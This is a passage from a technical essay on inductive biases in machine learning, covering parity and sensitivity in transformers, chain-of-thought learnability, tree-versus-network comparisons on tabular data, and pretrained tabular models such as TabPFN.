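Random networks do not favor every function that people would call simple. A short program can compute the parity of any number of attributes, yet parity is among the least likely functions for a random network. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) already noted that not all simple functions are likely. DNF length is not the right measure of the simplicity that random networks favor either, because parities are much less likely in the discrete network than many other functions with equally long formulas.

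The preference for simple functions also depends on the network's design. When Mingard and colleagues changed the scale of the weights, ReLU networks kept nearly the same bias but tanh networks did not. Damien Teney and colleagues, cited by Paren, attribute the bias to components such as the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum. In 2025 they designed networks with activation functions that favor complex hypotheses over simple ones. The usual preference for simplicity therefore comes from common designs, and a different design may suit a problem better.

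Paren compared an ordinary three-layer network with a transformer on learning the parity of half of the attributes. A transformer treats its input as a sequence of positions. In its attention layers, each position receives a weighted average of information from other positions, and the network computes the weights from the input.

Both networks learned this function for 16 attributes from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all cases. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, the ordinary network learned it for 22. The transformer did worse with more data unless it also trained for longer. These are its accuracies for 18 attributes:

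| Different training examples | Training cases, 10,000 steps | New cases, 10,000 steps | Training cases, steps in proportion to data | New cases, steps in proportion to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer mostly memorized its data. With 80,000 examples, it had not learned even the training cases after 10,000 steps, but it made no mistakes after 100,000. Both results for 8,000 examples come from 10,000 steps, so a difference of five percentage points may be due to chance. There are 48,620 parities of nine out of 18 attributes, and 20 random examples are enough to identify the right one with 95% probability. The difficulty is therefore in the search, as it is for other learners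 that rely on averages.

The transformer was better at ignoring wrong labels, which the ordinary network tended to memorize, but the ordinary network was better at learning long parities with few errors. Part of the difference may be because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and used a different learning rate and stronger penalties.

### Sensitivity and long inputs

For transformers, a useful measure of complexity is sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at a given case is the number of attributes that would change the label if their value changed. Average sensitivity is the mean over all cases. For the four test functions, with the conjunction including every attribute, it is:

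| Function | 20 attributes | 1,000 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.00004 | almost 0 |
| Disjoint pairs | 0.75 | almost 0 |
| Majority | 3.5 | 25 |
| Parity | 20 | 1,000 |

Majority is impractical to represent as a decision tree or a DNF formula, but its average sensitivity grows only with the square root of n, the number of attributes. Transformers learn majority well, even on inputs longer than those in training. They have much more trouble with parity, where flipping any single attribute always changes the output.

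*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) recounts Michael Hahn's 2020 proof that a simplified transformer with a fixed number of layers can't compute parity for inputs of every length. In this simplified type, each attention step copies information from a single position. Later researchers constructed more realistic transformers that can compute parity, but failed to reach these solutions by training.

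Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the gap between expressing and learning in three steps:

1. An attention layer averages over positions. On a long input, one attribute usually contributes only a small share of this average, so changing it has a small effect.
2. To compute parity, the network must turn this small effect into a different answer. It can do so through layer normalization, a standard component that rescales the values at each position and can magnify small differences.
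3. This also magnifies the effects of small changes to the weights. A setting of the weights that computes parity on long inputs therefore has close neighbors that compute very different functions.

They prove a lower bound on this effect for labels of 1 and −1. When the weights change by a tiny amount in a random direction, the average squared change in the output on very long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a term that becomes negligible in wide networks. This bound is close to 1 for parity, however small the change to the weights, and goes to zero for majority.

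Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points in the space of weights, and gradient descent is unlikely to reach them. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, as inputs got longer, the error around trained solutions became steeper for parity but not for majority. The theorem is about the limit of long inputs, so Paren's successes with up to 20 attributes do not contradict it.

Recurrent networks, which were common before transformers, learn parity easily and apply it correctly to longer inputs. They read one attribute at a time and update a memory. To compute parity, the memory only has to record whether the number of 1s so far is odd.

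### Writing intermediate steps

A transformer can keep a similar record by writing intermediate results before its answer, a method called chain of thought. For the input 1011, it could write the parity of the attributes read so far:

| Step | Attribute | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 = 1 | none | 1 |
| 2 | x2 = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | x3 = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | x4 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

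These results are the attributes y1 to y4 from the discussion of "grue", where replacing each x with a running parity turned the parity of all four into a single attribute. Writing steps therefore changes the representation language. The network has to learn a rule with two inputs and apply it n times, instead of learning one function of n attributes. Each step has a sensitivity of 2 however long the input is, and Hahn and Rofin found that the steep minima disappear. The steps also supply the shorter products that parity lacks, since each running parity includes one more attribute than the one before.

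Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derive upper bounds on the error of transformers with and without such steps. They consider an idealized learner that fits the examples with small weights, at a point where small changes to the weights have little effect. Their bound grows in proportion to the length of the input with written steps, and exponentially without them. A weak upper bound does not prove that learning fails, but their experiments also show that long products are difficult to learn. Their small transformers, trained to predict sums of products in a single pass, learned products of at most five attributes, and products of five took many times longer to learn than shorter ones.

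Steps also help when only some of the attributes matter. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example with eight attributes, four of which are relevant. The first two steps each give the parity of two relevant attributes, and the third combines the results to give the label. Training examples that include the steps therefore show the network which pairs to combine, whereas the labels alone provide this information only when all four attributes are considered together.

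*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which seeing intermediate steps provably helps a learner. A single linear threshold unit reads the last d bits of a sequence and appends a new bit, many times over. The final bit is the answer. A learner that sees only the inputs and answers needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d², but under standard cryptographic assumptions it can't find a good hypothesis in polynomial time. A learner that sees every intermediate bit can find suitable weights quickly by linear programming, as for any other threshold unit.

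This works only if the steps follow the same rule throughout. Joshi and colleagues consider two sources that always give correct steps and the same answers but use different rules. The input determines which source provides the steps, in a way that is hard to predict. They prove that learning can then be computationally hard again, even if every example is labeled with its source. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers.

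Learning can also be hard when the examples are not labeled by source. Joshi and colleagues prove that even a very large mixture of such examples can be computationally hard to learn from, although a small set of examples with steps from a single source can be enough to learn efficiently. All the steps are correct, so the difficulty comes from mixing the languages in which they are written. Another remedy is to let the learner request steps from particular sources as it trains. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that does this, and the number of examples with steps it needs from each source does not depend on the target error.

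In practice, a learner may have few examples with complete steps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* tests AdaBack, which shows the model part of a correct solution and rewards it for completing the rest. As the model improves, it sees less of the solution. The paper constructs a chain of parities, each involving two or three bits, that AdaBack can learn. Training on complete solutions and then using ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results without hints, fails on the same task.

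A network may need the written steps only during training. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* trains a transformer on complete steps, then replaces them in stages with blank positions, so that the hidden layers have to do the calculation instead. After training, the network computes the parity without writing any intermediate results.

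## Which biases fit real tables of data

Parity, majority and the MONK's problems are target functions that people chose, but in most applications nobody chooses the target function. The data are a table of records, such as patients or loan applications, and we can learn how much the choice of language matters on such tables only by measuring it.

### Small gaps in the early comparisons

Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991), in *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, compared the tree learner ID3 with the perceptron and with backpropagation, the standard way to train a network with hidden units. They trained each program on two thirds of the examples and averaged its accuracy on the rest over ten random divisions:

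| Data set | ID3 | Perceptron | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 89.0% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Chess endgames | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Hearing disorders | 75.5% | 73.5% | 77.7% |
| Heart disease | 71.2% | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Pronunciation of "A" sounds | 63.1% | 57.2% | 66.4% |

ID3 and backpropagation differed significantly only on soybean diseases and heart disease, although backpropagation took about 150 times as long to train. Heart disease was the only data set with numerical attributes. Shavlik and colleagues suggested that networks use numbers better than trees do, but they also cited a comparison on four numerical data sets in which trees did better on two.

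The perceptron came close to the other programs on three of the five data sets. Shavlik and colleagues took this as a sign that the data were easy, since threshold units could fit every soybean training set perfectly. That fit is weak evidence, because a threshold unit with the soybean data's 208 binary inputs has a VC dimension of 209 and could fit many arbitrary labellings of the about 193 examples in each training set. The perceptron's 92.9% accuracy on new cases is better evidence.

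A much narrower language also did surprisingly well. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, wrote a program called 1R, whose rules look at a single attribute and give one label for each of its values. He compared it with C4, an early version of C4.5, on 16 data sets. These are some of the results, averaged over 25 random divisions:

| Data set | Always the most common label | 1R | C4 |
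|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 61.4% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Votes, without the best attribute | 61.4% | 86.8% | 89.4% |
| Breast cancer | 70.3% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Thyroid disease | 95.2% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| Soybean diseases (47 examples) | 36.2% | 81.0% | 97.5% |
| Chess endgames | 52.2% | 67.6% | 99.2% |

On the datasets other than soybeans and chess, 1R was on average only 3.1 percentage points less accurate than C4. C4's trees had an average maximum depth of 6.6, but classifying a case took only 2.3 tests on average.

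The small gaps have different causes. In the congressional votes, one attribute carries nearly all the information, so any language that can test that attribute works well. In the breast cancer records, the attributes predict the outcome so poorly that neither program does much better than always guessing the most common label. Random errors have a similar effect, because they limit the accuracy of every learner.

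People may also have prepared the data to make learning easy, which Shavlik and colleagues considered likely. Holte checked the origin of each data set and found reason to suspect this for only two, chess and soybeans, the two on which 1R did worst. A chess expert had designed the endgame attributes while working with a special version of ID3. Those attributes made the problem easy for decision trees but not for one-attribute rules.

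Percentage points can make a difference look smaller than it is. *In Defense of C4.5* replied to Holte that the gap between 1R and C4.5 was still significant. On the thyroid records, for example, 1R's error rate was 2.8% and C4's was 0.9%, so 1R made about three times as many mistakes.

In *A Comparison of Prediction Accuracy, Complexity, and Training Time...*, Lim, Loh and Shih (2000) ran a much larger test. They compared 22 tree learners, nine statistical methods and two neural networks on 32 data sets, half of which were copies of the others with useless attributes added. POLYCLASS, a statistical method that fits smooth curves, had the highest average accuracy, but it was not significantly better than 20 of the others. Logistic regression, which can only express a weighted sum, came second. Training times varied much more than accuracy, from seconds to hours.

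Tuning can also change gaps of this size. Shavlik and colleagues used the same network settings on nearly all data sets, because they thought tuning the networks by hand for each one would be unfair to the other programs. This may have lowered backpropagation's accuracy somewhat.

### Boosting: a sum of small trees

Later tree learners improved on ID3 and C4.5 by combining many trees. The most successful method is boosting, which builds the trees one after another:

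1. Start with the same prediction for every case, such as the average label.
2. Calculate the difference between each training label and the current prediction.
3. Grow a small tree that predicts these differences, with a number at each leaf instead of a label.
4. Add the tree's output, usually scaled down, to the prediction, and return to step 2.

The final hypothesis is the sum of all the trees, with a threshold if the labels are 0 and 1. Summing the trees changes the representation language. For example, three trees that each test one attribute can together represent the majority function of three attributes. If all eight cases are equally likely, the starting prediction is 0.5. The tree for x1 adds 0.25 if x1 is 1 and subtracts 0.25 if it is 0, and the trees for x2 and x3 do the same. If s attributes are 1, the total is 0.5s − 0.25, which exceeds 0.5 exactly when s is at least 2.

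With 20 attributes, the majority function takes 20 trees with two leaves each, or a single tree with 352,716 leaves. The ten-pair function takes ten trees with three leaves each, one tree per pair.

Small trees still can't represent parity, even when added. A tree whose paths contain at most d tests is a polynomial of degree at most d, and adding such trees doesn't raise the degree. By Minsky and Papert's theorem, a sum of trees that computes the parity of 20 attributes must include a tree that tests all 20 on one path. Boosting also grows each tree greedily, so it has the same difficulty with the first split on XOR.

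### Why boosted trees were ahead in 2022

By the early 2020s, neural networks dominated work on images and text, but boosted trees usually did better on tables. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) tuned boosted trees, random forests and several kinds of network on tables with about 10,000 training examples. The tree-based learners were more accurate on average, however much tuning each method received. The researchers then altered the data in three ways to find out which biases were responsible.

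In one experiment, Grinsztajn and his co-authors smoothed the target function by replacing each training label with a weighted average of the labels of similar examples. They left the test labels unchanged. Even slight smoothing clearly reduced the accuracy of the tree-based learners but hardly affected the networks. Trees can follow abrupt changes in the target because their output jumps when a numerical attribute crosses a threshold. The networks' bias toward smooth functions was too strong for these data, so they had mostly failed to learn the irregular patterns that smoothing removed.

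In another experiment, removing the least informative attributes narrowed the gap between trees and an ordinary network, and adding attributes made of random numbers widened it. A tree can ignore an attribute by never testing it, while an ordinary network has to learn to reduce that attribute's weights. A transformer that first processes each attribute separately was less affected by uninformative attributes than the ordinary network.

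The researchers also rotated the data, so that each new column was a random mixture of all the old ones. This reversed the ranking of networks and trees, putting networks ahead. The ordinary network was as accurate as before, as expected from the rotation-invariance argument, while the trees lost accuracy. The original columns in these tables were each meaningful, and learners that treated them separately benefited from that.

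These experiments describe particular network designs on tables of one size. If the explanation is right, a network with different biases should do better.

### Building rules into a network

Katzir, Elidan and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Net-DNF*, had already tried to give networks some of the biases of tree-based learners. Their network consists of many blocks, each of which imitates a DNF formula:

1. The first layer learns the literals. Each one is a smoothed threshold unit whose output lies between −1 (false) and 1 (true).
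2. Each term adds up its d literals, subtracts d − 1.5 and applies tanh. With three true literals the result is tanh(1.5) = 0.91. If one of them is false, it is tanh(−0.5) = −0.46.
3. An OR unit adds up the outputs of the d terms in its block, adds d − 1.5 and applies tanh, so that one clearly true term is enough for a positive result.
4. The output layer takes a weighted sum of all the blocks, much as boosting adds up trees.

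Training does not change the AND and OR layers. Each block also receives a random subset of the attributes and learns which of those to ignore. A component called localization lets each block specialize in one region of the data.

Each literal is a weighted sum, so the language is richer than ordinary DNF. For example, a single literal can express the majority function. Selecting attributes also makes the network sensitive to rotation.

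Katzir and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured log loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct label a higher probability. These are the results with 128 blocks, or with an ordinary network of comparable width:

| Network | Eye movements | Gesture phases | Gas concentrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.986 | 1.314 | 0.242 |
| With DNF structure | 0.903 | 1.139 | 0.035 |
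| With attribute selection as well | 0.813 | 1.141 | 0.023 |
| With localization as well | 0.762 | 0.974 | 0.016 |

The DNF structure helped on all three data sets, and attribute selection helped on two. Without localization, adding blocks generally made the predictions worse, but the complete network improved as it grew. In further tests, it consistently outperformed ordinary networks and sometimes boosted trees. A bias toward rules therefore closed part of the gap between ordinary networks and boosted trees, although localization mattered about as much as the DNF structure on the gesture data.

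### TabArena and the end of a clear lead for trees

Most collections of test data contain tables that are poor evidence about ordinary practice. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept only 51. The rejected sets included duplicates, data generated from a formula, and images converted into tables. Only 12 of the 47 data sets they counted in the 2022 comparison by Grinsztajn and colleagues met their criteria.

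TabArena ranks learners by Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons. A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Erickson and colleagues tested 16 learners, most of them with 200 randomly chosen settings as well as the default. When they kept only the best setting for each learner, CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, came first. When they combined the predictions from several settings of the same learner, the best networks matched or beat boosted trees.

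Whether trees or networks ranked higher therefore depended on what the researchers did with the results of tuning. A combination of all the learners was more accurate than any single one, which suggests that trees and networks make partly different mistakes. Erickson and colleagues call the contest between them a "false dichotomy".

The fitting method also matters when two algorithms use the same language. A random forest averages its trees, so its hypotheses are sums of trees, as they are in boosting. But a forest grows each tree independently, while boosting fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which reproduces TabArena's ranking from June 2026, puts tuned random forests about 260 points behind boosting, which means they would lose about four out of five comparisons.

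On the 33 TabArena data sets with at most 10,000 training examples and 500 attributes, a pretrained network called TabPFNv2 beat both boosted trees and ordinary networks by a large margin.

### A bias learned from synthetic tables

TabPFN is a transformer that has learned how to learn from tables. The company Prior Labs develops it, and several rival models now use the same approach. Prior Labs' *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) shows that its training tables come from structural causal models, in which each variable depends on some of the others through a given function. Training works roughly as follows:

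1. A program generates a random causal model and uses it to produce the rows of a table.
2. It chooses one variable as the label and some of the others as attributes.
3. It hides the labels of some rows, and the transformer predicts them from the remaining rows.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the transformer's weights to make the hidden labels more probable, and the process repeats with millions of tables.

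After this, the weights usually stay fixed. A user supplies a new table with only some rows labelled, and the transformer predicts the missing labels without training on that table.

The ideal prediction for this kind of training is a weighted vote. If the labels contain no errors, the vote includes every function that fits the labelled rows, weighted in proportion to how often the program generates it. The choice of synthetic tables therefore sets the preference bias.

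In the oatmeal example, suppose the program generated only conjunctions, and produced "hot AND bright" three times as often as "hot AND bright AND NOT reeking". Only these two conjunctions fit the five tried bowls, so the ideal prediction would be a 75% chance that bowl 111 is tasty. If the frequencies were reversed, it would be 25%. If the program generated all 256 functions equally often, the ideal prediction for every untried bowl would be 50%, no matter how many synthetic tables the transformer was trained on.

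A causal model can favor the properties that Grinsztajn and his co-authors found in real tables. If each variable depends on only a few others, most columns will help little in predicting the label. Each column is also a separate variable, so its axis has a meaning. A designer can include functions with abrupt jumps and control how often they occur. None of this requires restricting what the transformer can express, although the transformer may still fail to learn some of the functions the program generates.

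A model can also get its bias from real tables. Prior Labs released one version of TabPFN-2.5 trained only on synthetic tables and another, Real-TabPFN-2.5, trained further on real ones. Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* lists Real-TabPFN-2.5 as the best pretrained model on TabArena at the time. This suggests that the synthetic tables still differed from real ones in ways that affected performance.

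### Rankings and size limits in late 2026

The original TabPFN of 2022 could handle only about 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' *Introducing Scaling Mode for TabPFN* (2025) lists limits of 10,000 rows and 500 attributes for TabPFNv2 (January 2025), and 100,000 rows and 2,000 attributes for TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025). Scaling Mode raised TabPFN-2.5's row limit to 10 million. TabPFN-3.5 handles up to a million rows without such a mode, according to Prior Labs' *Meet TabPFN-3.5*.

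Pretrained models that accept large tables do not always predict well on them. *Beyond IID* (June 2026) introduced BeyondArena, a successor to TabArena with 142 data sets. Pretrained models did significantly better than all other learners on half of the data sets, and at least one of them matched the best other learner on another 20%. They did clearly worse on 42. An analysis that included TabPFN-3 found that having more than 100,000 training rows and having grouped data each significantly predicted worse results for pretrained models.

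In grouped data, the test cases come from groups absent from the training set, such as a new hospital. A learner then needs a bias toward patterns that hold across hospitals. A pretrained model may lack this bias if its synthetic tables draw the labelled and unlabelled rows from the same source. But part of the gap came from how the researchers prepared the data, since TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially on grouped tables when they left out their own preparation step. Several of them helped develop TabPFN or a rival pretrained model, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of pretrained models.

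Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 has since taken first place on BeyondArena. That overall ranking doesn't show which learner is best on the largest tables or on grouped ones.

The newest pretrained models also lead on moderately large tables. In October 2026, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* compared nine pretrained models with three boosted-tree programs and logistic regression on 19 data sets of 435 to 48,800 rows. LimiX-2 came first, followed by Kumo-Tabular, TabPFN-3.5, TabFM and Causilo, but the differences among these five were not significant. All five were significantly better than the four older methods, none of which came first on any data set. Eight of the nine pretrained models tied for the best score on the second MONK's problem, on which ID3 and CN2 had failed.

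The differences in accuracy are smaller than you might expect from the ranking. The next table shows average ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. "Mixed" tables contain both numerical and categorical attributes.

| Rows | Attributes | Best pretrained model | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Numerical | 93.7% | 91.2% |
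| Up to 1,000 | Mixed | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | Numerical | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | Mixed | 85.5% | 83.4% |
| Over 10,000 | Numerical | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| Over 10,000 | Mixed | 89.2% | 87.6% |

LimiX-2 is 830 Elo points ahead of the best boosted-tree program, yet the gaps in this table are all between 1.6 and 2.6 percentage points. Elo depends on how often a model wins, not by how much. Kalelioğlu also ran the older methods with default settings, and tuning would probably have reduced the gaps.

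A model that can't use all the rows may lose its advantage. *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a pretrained model. In Kalelioğlu's test, it used samples of at most 16,384 training rows from the larger tables with two labels. Only one of these tables, about electricity, had purely numerical attributes. The model scored 95.6% on it, while XGBoost, a boosted-tree program that used all the training rows, scored 97.0%.

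Simple languages can still suit particular tables better than more flexible ones. On a table of employees' access permissions, where one attribute has 7,518 different values, logistic regression did better than all three boosted-tree programs and two of the pretrained models, including TabPFN-3. Logistic regression gives each value its own weight, while a tree has to separate the values through a series of tests. LimiX-2 scored higher, with 89.8% against logistic regression's 86.3%, but it is much slower. Across all the data sets, it averaged 112 seconds on a powerful graphics processor to learn from one training set and predict the test cases, while logistic regression took 0.7 seconds and XGBoost took 0.3 on ordinary processors.
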